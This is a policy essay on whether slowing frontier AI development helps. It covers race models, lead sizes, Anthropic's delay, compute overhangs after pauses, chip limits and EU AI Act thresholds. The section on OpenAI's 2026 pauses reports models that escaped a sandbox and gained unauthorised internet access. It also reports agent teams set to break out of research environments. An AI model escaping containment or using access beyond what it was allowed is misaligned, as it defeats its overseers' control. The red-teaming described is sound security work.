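Slowing a race has a drawback even if nobody overtakes the developers who slow down. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models teams that can follow safety rules or ignore them. In its main example, a team that ignores the rules works 1.5 times as fast but has a probability p of a setback that wipes out all its gains.

Suppose the final prize is near and is much larger than any profit along the way. Two safe teams share the prize. Two unsafe teams also share it but finish in two-thirds of the time, which makes it worth 1.5 times as much per period, and they lose it with probability p. Both teams are therefore better off unsafe if 1.5 × (1 − p) is more than 1, which means p is below one-third.

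Each team has a further incentive to be unsafe, because an unsafe team wins the whole prize against a safe rival. Since teams copy whoever does best, unsafe behaviour spreads unless the risk, p, is above 78%. Regulation therefore helps when p is between 33% and 78%, where all the teams would gain from safety but drift away from it. Below 33%, a safety rule only delays the benefits, and above 78%, teams are careful without one.

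As the number of teams grows, the upper limit rises until no level of risk keeps every team careful. A single unsafe team can win against many safe ones, so a rule is dangerous if it leaves even one fast team uncovered.

If the prize is far away, teams depend mainly on the profits they make along the way, and they lose those profits if they are caught breaking the safety rules. Within some range of risk, they therefore play safe even though all of them would gain from going faster, and stricter monitoring leaves them worse off.

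These limits depend on whose welfare counts. Han and colleagues count only the teams' gains and losses. Their results for a near prize stay the same when the teams share the damage from a setback, but that version also leaves out the public. People who would suffer from a disaster and get little of the prize would want regulation to start well below 33%.

### How long are the leads?

A rule that delays a developer by three months matters a great deal if its nearest careless rival is two months behind, and much less if that rival is two years behind. Dario Amodei says American companies are seldom more than a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese developers by more than six to 12 months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report.

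He runs one of the companies concerned, but Epoch AI reached a similar figure, estimating early in 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. For open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, it put the average lag behind the best closed models at about three months in late 2025.

The gap between released models may since have narrowed. A hostile article about Amodei's plans on Freedom Bunker (2026), a site that reposts articles, says that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model published on 4 November, came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index. A single index is weak evidence, because a model can match another on a set of tests and still be worse at long, messy work. The article also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are holding back models far stronger than any they have released. If so, comparisons of public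 models understate the American lead.

With leads of this size, a rule that slowed every American developer by three months would leave them three to nine months ahead of China, but if it applied only to the leading developer, an American rival could overtake it.

### Do developers leave?

Companies do move computing work abroad. Chinese companies, for example, rent chips in Southeast Asia. There is much less evidence that a leading developer has moved its laboratory to escape a safety rule.

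Companies have withheld products, though. In 2024 Meta said it would not offer EU customers its Llama models that handle images as well as text, and blamed unpredictable regulation. Apple kept its new AI features off European iPhones that year, blaming the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, and released most of them there in 2025. Neither company was reacting to a compute rule. Their decisions kept products from European customers but did not move research to a less careful place.

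A company may also delay a model when no law requires it. In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff worried that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could help someone make biological weapons. The company tested the model for almost a week before deciding that it was less capable than staff had feared, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025). Amodei called the decision to wait "painful" because of the competition, so even a few days' delay can matter to a company.

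How easily a developer can escape a rule depends on what triggers it. A limit on training applies to data centres inside the country, so a developer can avoid it by training elsewhere. The EU's AI Act applies to any model a company puts on the European market, wherever it was trained, so a developer that still wants European customers cannot avoid it by moving abroad.

### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that developers must slow down, though he still thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. Anthropic had already moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. The delay is at least six weeks, which is about 12% of a 12-month lead or 23% of a six-month lead.

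The true loss is probably smaller. Small-scale research continued during the delay, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), and the company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than 100 to follow. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that the company also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. These are the company's own figures, and the sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, from Tech Trenches, points out that no outsider saw the original November date or can check when the training starts.

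An earlier delay may have been more damaging. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from February to June, and Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as writing that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

Amodei now wants a law for all frontier developers in the United States. One part covers recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. After training a much more capable model, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation, and a regulator could extend the wait. Safety research would be exempt. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that he prefers limits based on what a model can do to caps on compute, and that smaller companies would be exempt.

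Researchers could keep working with the older model during a 60- to 90-day wait to use a new one, so the wait would set them back by less than its full length. The full length would be between a sixth and a half of a lead of six to 12 months. If the new model would have made researchers 25% faster, an 80-day wait sets them back 16 days. If it would have made them twice as fast, the wait sets them back 40 days. The developer loses time again with every major model, so the total depends on how often such models arrive and how much of the research they do.

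Anthropic's own waiting period is only 14 days. Global News takes the difference as a sign of competitive pressure. This fits the argument about one-sided rules, which is that a company acting alone accepts a fraction of the delay it would accept if its competitors had to wait too.

Critics reply that the law would bind American laboratories but not Chinese ones, and some also accuse Amodei of self-interest. According to Diario TI, he would address the first objection by combining the law with chip export controls and limits on China's remote access to data centres, so that Chinese developers slow down too. The plan therefore depends on how well those controls work.

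### Spending a lead, and getting rivals to follow

A lead reduces risk only if the leading developer uses it to improve safety. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader uses its whole advantage this way, but a real company may prefer to launch sooner or widen the gap. In that case, a rule that makes the company spend three months on security and testing can reduce risk, even though its rival catches up by three months.

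This works only if there is something useful to do with the time. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He thinks researchers can learn a lot from today's models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But that is longer than the lead of six to 12 months he describes, so American developers could not take that much time without falling behind China unless they persuaded it to slow down too.

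Rivals might slow down too. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma between two countries. Each country gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, racing is the better choice whatever the other country does.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that one country's choice can influence the other's. If the rival is certain to race when the first country does, then with these payoffs restraint is better as long as there is more than a two-thirds chance that the rival will respond with restraint. They warn that only the order of the payoffs matters, so the two-thirds shouldn't be taken literally. Still, a government that assumes its rival will race regardless has already assumed most of what it needs to conclude that it should race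 too.

The evidence from companies is mixed. Amodei says that other employers become interested in a responsible practice when recruits tell them it is why they chose Anthropic. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the access of an employee, and a White House accord with leading AI companies then advocated similar steps. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that OpenAI also wants to pace. But Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to an article on Freedom Bunker.

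Legislators can avoid relying on goodwill by making a rule take effect only when rivals accept a similar one, but then a single refusal can block it for ever. Tech Trenches makes this complaint about Anthropic's June pledge, which applied only if every competitor slowed down too. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, has the same problem because it cannot enter into force until all 44 listed states have ratified it.

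A developer can also start careful and stay careful only while its rival does. Han and colleagues include teams that behave this way. In a long race with weak monitoring, these teams hold out against unsafe rivals over a wider range of risks than teams that are always safe. In a short race they do no better, because the unsafe team keeps the head start it gained before they responded.

A law could require a short wait immediately and a longer one once rivals accept it too. Based on Anthropic's numbers, the wait might be 14 days for a company acting alone and 60 to 90 days when its competitors also have to wait.

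## Pauses and caps followed by a jump

A pause can cause trouble when it ends, even if every developer obeyed it. Chips may have improved in the meantime, and developers could then do several years' worth of scaling in a few months. Safety researchers would have little time to study each model before a much stronger one replaced it. Critics of pauses call this stored-up progress an overhang, and some think it would leave the world worse off than if nobody had paused.

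### Spare chips and stored progress

The word "overhang" had an earlier meaning. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "hardware overhang" for the case in which programmers learn to build a human-level AI only after the world has far more computing power than one copy needs. Whoever has the program could then run a vast number of copies, or run them very fast, without waiting for more chips. This kind of overhang could arise without any regulation.

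Some spare hardware of this sort already exists, because developers need far more chips to train a model than to run a copy of it. A reader commenting on *Cruxes for overhang*, an article by the research group AI Impacts, guessed that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips but could run it on about eight. If so, the training cluster could have run about 1,250 copies at once.

In arguments about pauses, an overhang is the capability that developers could quickly gain once a restriction ends, mostly by training with more compute. AI Impacts suggests measuring it in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A developer that is limited to training runs of 10^26 FLOP but has the chips, money and skill for a run of 10^28 has an overhang of two orders of magnitude.

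If factories keep making chips during a training cap, developers will have more chips when the cap ends, both for training models and for running copies of them.

### The case against a pause

The argument that a pause backfires through an overhang has four premises:

1. Chips and methods keep improving while the restriction lasts.
2. The restriction ends suddenly, or developers find a way round it.
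3. Developers then scale up at once, to roughly where they would have been without it.
4. The sudden rise does more harm than the extra time did good.

Critics pressed this argument in 2023, after an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause on training anything more powerful than GPT-4. They expected any real pause to leave out chip research, because chips have many other uses. They also doubted that governments would phase out a pause carefully. Pressure to lift it would grow as countries outside it caught up, and politicians might lift it all at once.

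Supporters of a pause disagreed about when it should start and how long it should last. Hardly anyone in the 2023 debate defended a six-month pause, since developers probably needed longer than that to prepare their next big model anyway. Some wanted to wait until just before AI became dangerous, when researchers would have the most informative models to study. But a jump at the end of such a pause would take developers straight into the dangerous range. Others wanted to pause until governments had set up a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration to vet large models one by one. That makes a jump less likely, because licensing would replace the ban.

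### Three years at 10^26 FLOP

Suppose the largest training runs use 10^26 FLOP when governments cap them at that level for three years. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, without the cap, the largest run three years later would use 125 times as much compute, or 1.25 × 10^28 FLOP.

When the cap ended, how much of that gap developers could close would depend on the chip supply. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continued, and the world's stock of chips grew at the same pace, the stock would be 15.6 times as large after three years. A developer using the same share of the world's chips as before, for the same number of days, could then do a run of 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP.

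The fivefold trend is faster than this because developers have also been training for longer and using a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have become about 1.4 times as long each year. If runs kept lengthening at that rate for three more years, a developer could do a run 43 times the size of the cap, though it would take longer to finish. Epoch also thinks runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, and that developers will reach this limit around 2027. Growth might therefore slow even without a cap, in which case 125 is too high.

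Now suppose investors lost interest during the cap, so developers had no more to spend at the end than at the beginning. Chip performance per dollar has improved 1.49-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, the same money would buy 3.3 times as much compute after three years.

| When the cap ends | Largest run, compared with the cap | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Same budget, better chips | 3.3 times | 25% |
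| Chip production continues | 15.6 times | 57% |
| Chip production continues and runs get longer | 43 times | 78% |
| Full catch-up | 125 times | 100% |

The last column measures the gap in orders of magnitude because each tenfold increase in compute tends to improve performance by roughly the same amount. Cheaper chips alone close only a quarter of the gap. Most of the growth in training compute comes from spending, which has been rising 3.5-fold a year.

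The first row may still be too reassuring, because it ignores the chips that companies already own. The largest data centre known to Epoch, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. If each H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second and a training run achieves 40% of that, Colossus 2 could complete a 10^26 run in two days and a 1.25 × 10^28 run in about eight months. So if governments imposed this cap today, the hardware for most of the jump would already exist, even if investment then fell. The owner would have to divert the chips from customers and experiments, which it might well do after waiting three years.

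Better methods don't accumulate in the same way under a cap, because developers can use most of them in runs below the limit and keep improving their models. Some methods help only at larger scale, so developers couldn't benefit from those until the cap was lifted. Under a ban on all training, nearly all new methods would accumulate until the ban ended.

This is one reason estimates of the jump differ so much. One critic of pauses calculated that a three-year pause could make the next run effectively 32,000 times larger, with a factor of 64 from chips, 64 from methods and 8 from spending. For chips, the critic assumed a new generation every year, each four times as good as the last. If Epoch's 3.3 replaces the 64 for chips, the next run would still be about 1,700 times larger.

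### Would investment continue?

Defenders of pauses reply that nearly everything developers need to scale up depends on their own demand. If developers can't train bigger models, they order fewer chips, chipmakers spend less on research, and fewer people enter the field. Some of the work put off under a cap also has to be done in sequence. Epoch estimates that a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so a developer that waited until the cap ended to start building couldn't use its new chips for about two years.

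The critics answer that a cap on the largest training runs would not restrict the rest of the market. Companies would still want chips to run existing models for their customers. Epoch AI reports that much of the world's AI compute goes to others besides the top developers, so a cap on those developers' training runs would directly affect only part of the demand for chips.

But demand for running models depends on how exciting the models are. The computing power of newly sold chips grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If investors stopped expecting better models, growth could fall well below 2.5-fold a year during the cap. So the table's second row is closer to an upper limit for chips than a forecast, at least if the cap lasts for years.

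Developers also learn by doing. AI Impacts points out that a company would do better at a 10^28 run if it had done a 10^27 run a year earlier. New models earn money for the next ones, help researchers write code and attract staff. A capped developer would lose some of these benefits, and having the chips for a larger run would not make up for the loss.

Compute also speeds up the search for better methods, because researchers need it for their experiments. A rough estimate of how much this could matter comes from the AI Futures Model, built by Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. With Kokotajlo's settings, the model normally predicts that AI will be able to take over coding at a leading AI company in 2030. In a 2026 run, one of the model's developers stopped all growth in training and experiment compute from the start of 2027, and the date moved to 2039, lengthening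 the wait from three years to 12. This is mainly because experiment compute accounts for about 70% of the growth in research effort in the model.

Stopping the growth two years later, at the start of 2029, delayed automated coding by only about a year, to March 2031, because developers in the model already had most of the compute they needed by 2029. The run doesn't test the jump, because the restriction never ends. The restriction is also much broader than a cap on single training runs, which would let developers keep buying chips for experiments. But the result is evidence against the assumption that methods would improve at full speed if the chip supply stopped growing.

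Some people oppose pauses because they expect investment to collapse. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, made this argument in the discussion of *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a reply to one of his posts. He said that the financial structure behind today's data centres probably wouldn't survive a pause. He expected determined companies and governments to look for other routes to advanced AI, perhaps ones that are harder to monitor and need fewer chips from the present supply chain. That could be a danger, but it and the overhang can't both be at full strength, because a collapse in investment would leave far fewer new chips for a jump, and continued investment would give developers less reason to abandon the present approach.

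### What the waiting time is worth

A jump is bad for safety because researchers miss the chance to study the models in between. But a cap gives them more time to study the models they already have. The three-year example allows a rough comparison of these effects.

If chip production continues during the cap, developers leap to runs 15.6 times the cap's size when it ends, then resume the usual fivefold growth a year. They would have reached that size after about 20.5 months without the cap, but reach it after 36 months with it. Later progress happens at the same pace in both cases, but 15.5 months later with the cap. Researchers therefore get 36 months with models at the capped level instead of 20.5 months with steadily improving models.

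They benefit from the cap if they learn more than 57% as much per month from the capped models as they would have learned from the better ones. This break-even figure always equals the share of the gap that closes at once, so the other rows of the table can be read the same way. If only cheaper chips are available, the capped models need to be just 25% as useful. If developers catch up completely, the figure is 100%, and the cap brings no benefit to make up for the models that were skipped.

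Critics think the true value is low. They say that before GPT-3 in 2020, safety researchers had hardly any capable systems to study, and that much of the theory they produced has been of little use since. Others in the 2023 debate thought this too harsh. Either way, researchers under a cap today would have far better models to study than they had then, which should raise the value.

The calculation counts a jump between two harmless models as being as bad as a jump into dangerous territory, although AI Impacts argues that time matters most when models are close to being very dangerous. It leaves out better methods, which would make the capped models more informative and also more dangerous. It also leaves out the benefit of delay. If developers would have built a catastrophic system within the three years, the cap delays the catastrophe, whatever happens afterwards.

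### Jumps in other technologies

If restrictions usually led to jumps, other industries should provide examples. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looks for them in a dataset of 135 entries on the cost and output of technologies and a collection of 21 case studies of technical progress. A technology counted only if it stopped improving for an outside reason, such as a law or a war, and then caught up quickly because something it depended on had improved in the meantime.

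The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when factories switched to production for the Second World War, and didn't properly resume until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose very fast for two years, but they did not quite return to the pre-war trend before progress stopped again. Record-breaking cars are also a hobby for a few rich enthusiasts, so a useful engine could exist for years before anyone put it in one.

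Progress in optical cables looks more like the predicted jump, since it paused and then returned fully to its trend. But the pause had a technical cause, because engineers needed three separate improvements to work together before they could build the next generation of cable. Alcohol would be a better test, because the United States banned it by law from 1920 to 1933. There are no good figures for production costs, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

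AI Impacts concludes that overhangs are uncommon and that AI progress would more likely resume at its old pace or a slower one after a pause. A reader of AI Impacts objected that most technologies are limited by how fast research on them advances, and a ban stops that research. But AI may be limited by compute, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone is training frontier models.

The objection is fair but weaker than it seems. In the three-year example, cheaper chips closed only a quarter of the gap, and closing the rest required somebody to keep buying chips in growing numbers. Jet engines improved without help from racing drivers, who were a negligible part of the market, but AI developers are a large part of the market for AI chips.

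The history of AI offers some support for the objection. In 2012, researchers in Toronto trained AlexNet, an image-recognition model, on two graphics cards made for video games. Gamers had by then paid for years of chip development that AI researchers had barely used. Over the next few years, the compute used in the largest training runs grew more than tenfold a year, according to OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018). This shows how fast developers can take up spare hardware, although no ban had kept them from using it earlier. A similar rise today would also cost vastly more, because it would start from data centres rather than two graphics cards.

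A reader commenting on *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* suggested the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, which limited battleships, as an example. After the treaties lapsed, the United States built warships very quickly, and by the reader's count its aircraft carrier force grew about eightfold during the Second World War. The article's author looked into it and found signs of an overhang in the US navy and perhaps Italy's, but not in those of the other great powers. He also came to distrust the data, some of which seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten.

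Another reader said the Americans built so many carriers because they were at war. That weakens the case as an example of stored technology. It is still relevant as a warning about AI, because spending drives most of the growth in training compute, and a government that ended a pause in a military panic might spend with little restraint.

### How restrictions end

A cap can lead to a jump only if it ends or developers evade it. AI Impacts lists several ways a cap could end suddenly. The law might expire, a court might strike it down, or a rival's breakthrough might frighten the government into repealing it.

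Governments more often extend a restriction or replace it. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, which combine genetic material from different organisms. Strict guidelines replaced the halt after a conference at Asilomar in California in 1975, and the rules are still tighter than they were before the halt. A temporary ban can also drive away investors and staff who fear that it will become permanent, as AI Impacts notes, and they may not return quickly.

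But there was no arms race over recombinant DNA. A pause on AI is under pressure from the first day if it leaves out a capable rival, or if it includes the rival but can't verify what the rival does. Sudden repeal of an AI pause would probably be more likely than the record of ordinary regulation suggests.

Legislators could write a gradual phase-out of the cap into the law. For example, after three years the ceiling on training runs could rise tenfold a year instead of disappearing. Because the uncapped trend would still have been growing fivefold a year, developers would halve their gap to it every year and catch up in about seven years. Progress would be faster than usual throughout, so critics say that phasing out a cap cannot fully solve the problem. Still, spreading a tenfold rise over a year leaves time to test the models along the way. An emergency repeal would cancel the schedule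 along with the cap.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI paused frontier training twice in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company did so in August, and moved resources to safety, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September, another model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company resumed both its internal use of frontier models and training by trial and reward on 1 October.

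These pauses were far too short to test the argument. At a rate of fivefold a year, training compute grows by about 5% in 11 days, and by only about 20% even over the six weeks of Anthropic's delay. Nobody could distinguish a jump of that size from the ordinary differences between one model and the next.

The pause was also too short to affect investment. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. A chipmaker has no reason to cancel a factory because a customer stops training for 11 days and is expected back, but it might have good reason to if a law stopped that customer for three years.

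The September pause is a clearer example of what developers can do with the time. OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, which allowed them to escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI then fixed the flaws and tightened its network.

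OpenAI could do this with models it already had, which suggests that a month with existing models has some value. But the work was mainly on security and may not reveal much about how a much more capable model would behave. In a separate review, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

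### Limiting chips as well as training

If the jump comes mainly from chips that pile up during a cap, governments could limit the chips too. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would combine a cap on training FLOP, enforced by tamper-proof hardware, with export controls and quotas on chip production. They took most of the mechanisms from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI, and they admit that some of the hardware isn't ready.

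In the three-year example, freezing chip production at its starting level would help a lot. The world's stock would still grow because factories would keep making chips. But if no chips wore out, it would be about 3.7 times as large after three years, instead of 15.6 times with sales growing 2.5-fold a year. Developers could then close 27% of the gap at once, down from 57%.

Al Ramiah and colleagues also want an expert panel to revise the ceiling as methods improve, because a fixed ceiling would allow increasingly capable models. But if the panel lowers the ceiling whenever developers learn to get the same capability from less compute, better methods accumulate unused along with the chips. Lowering the ceiling therefore makes the rule stronger while it lasts but increases the jump if it fails.

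A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in 2026 would impose a moratorium on new data centres in the United States. Leicht had argued that a pause with a realistic chance of passing would lack important parts such as export controls. A reader of *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* pointed out that the Sanders bill would ban exports of advanced American AI chips to countries without comparable laws to protect humanity, workers and the environment.

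Chipmakers would probably produce less because they would have fewer new data centres to supply and fewer countries to sell to, so the bill might slow the accumulation of chips without setting a production quota. But a moratorium on new data centres does not stop a company from using its existing ones for one very large run. On the earlier estimate, Colossus 2 could do a run of 1.25 × 10^28 FLOP in eight months without adding any chips.

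## Thresholds that push work into uncounted methods

Training compute is only part of what makes a model capable. Developers can also improve a model by training it more efficiently, using more compute each time it runs, or building on an existing model. Critics argue that if training compute alone triggers legal duties, developers will put more effort into these other methods.

A developer that uses uncounted methods to stay below a threshold is usually just avoiding the rule. Suppose a developer planned to use 2 × 10^25 FLOP but finds a way to build an equally capable model with 9 × 10^24, which exempts it from the EU's duties for the largest models. The public loses the protection of those duties, but the model is no more dangerous than the one the developer would have built without the rule. The rule backfires only if looking for ways around it makes equally dangerous capabilities arrive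 sooner, reach more developers or become harder to detect.

Better training methods spread capability most widely. A method that matches a $100 million run with a tenth of the compute cuts the price to about $10 million, which far more organisations could afford. Using more compute at inference spreads capability less, because anyone who downloads or steals the model also needs a lot of chips to get the most out of it. But it is harder for a regulator to detect than one long training run with the same compute, because it is scattered over millions of requests. Building on an existing model is often both cheap and hard to detect.

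### How the EU draws its line

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Its provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies the threshold, though only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

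Providers should count all the compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and generating private synthetic data. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100. It must also count the compute behind existing weights it builds into the model. It may leave out safety tests, failed experiments and research that only produces better techniques. A provider can therefore spend heavily on finding efficient methods without bringing its models closer to the threshold.

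A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission admits that few modifications are currently that large, but much smaller ones can matter. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, studied techniques such as fine-tuning and teaching models to use tools. These typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, yet most improved performance on a relevant test as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have.

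The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that this panel met in person for the first time on 23 November. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is an exception.

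But the timing favours developers below the threshold. A provider that expects to cross it must notify the Commission within two weeks, even if training hasn't finished. A developer that stays below it normally doesn't have to notify the Commission, and if the Commission designates its model, the extra duties start only when the developer learns of the decision. Staying below could therefore give a developer months on the market without those duties, even if the Commission eventually designates its model.

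The European Commission can change the threshold itself through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and its *General FAQ* says it must do so when technology requires it. Most of the pressure is to raise it. Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local firms. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review among the Commission's priorities for 2026. In April, however, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update.

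The threshold was still 10^25 in September 2026 and seems not to have changed by late November. The EU's Digital Omnibus, which postponed other parts of the Act in July, left the rules for general-purpose models on their original timetable, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August. By 1 September it had requested information from about 30 AI companies, according to 聯合新聞網's *歐盟AI法規面臨競爭與企業出走壓力 智庫籲重審標準*.

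A higher compute threshold would leave more room below it for efficient models. The European Commission says that "the most advanced models" is not a fixed level of capability, so the threshold is meant to follow the frontier. That makes sense if the main danger comes from abilities nobody has seen before, but less sense if it comes from a particular ability, such as helping someone make a pathogen, because a model keeps that ability when better models appear.

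### Hooker's critique and the case for a filter

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold will soon cover the wrong models. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 that year, he similarly warned that smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered.

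One of Hooker's examples is Falcon 180B, an open-weight model with 180 billion parameters, released in September 2023. By the following spring, Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, was outperforming it. Llama was 22 times smaller but used only about five times less training compute, because it trained on much more text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. Falcon trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama on 15 trillion, which gives about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon and 7.2 × 10^23 for Llama. A fivefold drop in seven months is still large and supports Hooker's argument, though less strongly than a 22-fold drop would.

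In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend thresholds as a first filter. Because capability tends to rise with compute, a threshold can identify the models that regulators should examine more closely. They don't think a threshold is enough by itself and see capability tests as a supplement. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) adds that governments often learn what a model can do only after training or even release, whereas developers know roughly how much compute they will use before training starts. He concedes that major algorithmic improvements would weaken his case.

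The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Hooker mostly criticizes using a compute threshold alone to decide how a model is regulated, which Heim and Koessler also oppose. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) similarly calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advises governments to replace the metric if it stops working.

But calling the threshold a filter doesn't fully answer the worry about incentives. Compute may predict capability well among developers who ignore the threshold but badly among those who plan around it. Heim and Koessler's most promising alternative is "effective compute", which adjusts the FLOP count for the efficiency of the methods, so doubling its efficiency would bring a developer no closer to escaping the rule. But measuring efficiency is much harder than counting chips.

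### Inference compute

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that using more compute at inference could make a model trained below a threshold as powerful as those above it. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in one design may require only 10^24 in another that compensates with more compute at inference.

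That hundredfold saving is only an illustration. Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that developers could often cut training compute about tenfold by using ten to a hundred times as much compute each time the model is run, and could cut it further on tasks where a computer can easily check the answers. Ord also points out that these techniques plateau. Someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times as much inference compute might be unable to use most of it without much more research.

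Ansari compares the EU's AI Act, Biden's Executive Order 14110 and the UK's emerging code of practice, and finds that none attaches a duty to inference. Of the three, only the AI Act is binding, because Trump has revoked the order and the British code is not law. The finding also covers only what triggers duties. Once a model crosses the EU's threshold, its provider must keep assessing its risks for as long as it is in use, so the gap is limited to models that never cross the threshold.

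Legislators could add inference compute to the threshold, but Ord objects that whether a model crosses it would then depend on how people use the model as well as on the model itself. The same model might be harmless when answering a question in two seconds and dangerous when working on a problem for a week. Monitoring use would also be difficult. Ansari reviews 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and finds that 15 have some commercial technology behind them, but none is adequate against a capable state that runs the models itself.

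### Do developers stay just below the line?

Firms cluster below size limits in other regulation. Many French labour laws, including the duty to set up a works council, apply once a firm reaches 50 employees. *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported in 2012 that France had 2.4 times as many companies with 49 employees as with 50. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 and estimated that the rules cost firms the same as a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the total loss at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely.

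Not all of this clustering is real. Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier (2010) found that it is much weaker in French payroll data than in tax records, where firms state their own headcount. Some firms seem to have reported fewer employees than they had. The same could happen with compute, because AI developers also report their own figures and no government has an independent technical way to check them (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). The EU accepts estimates within a 30% margin, so a developer could honestly report 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that had used 1.04 × 10^25.

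French firms of 1,000 people don't shrink to 49, and the same logic applies to AI. Suppose each tenfold increase in training compute is worth V to a developer, and crossing the line costs it c in compliance. A developer that wants to train with C FLOP should stay below the line only if

V × log₁₀(C / 10^25) < c

For a small developer with V at €20 million and c at €2 million, this holds for runs up to 26% above the line. For a large developer with V at €1 billion and the same c, it holds only up to about 0.5% above. These values are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. A threshold with moderate duties tempts developers that would have ended up near it anyway and hardly affects the leaders.

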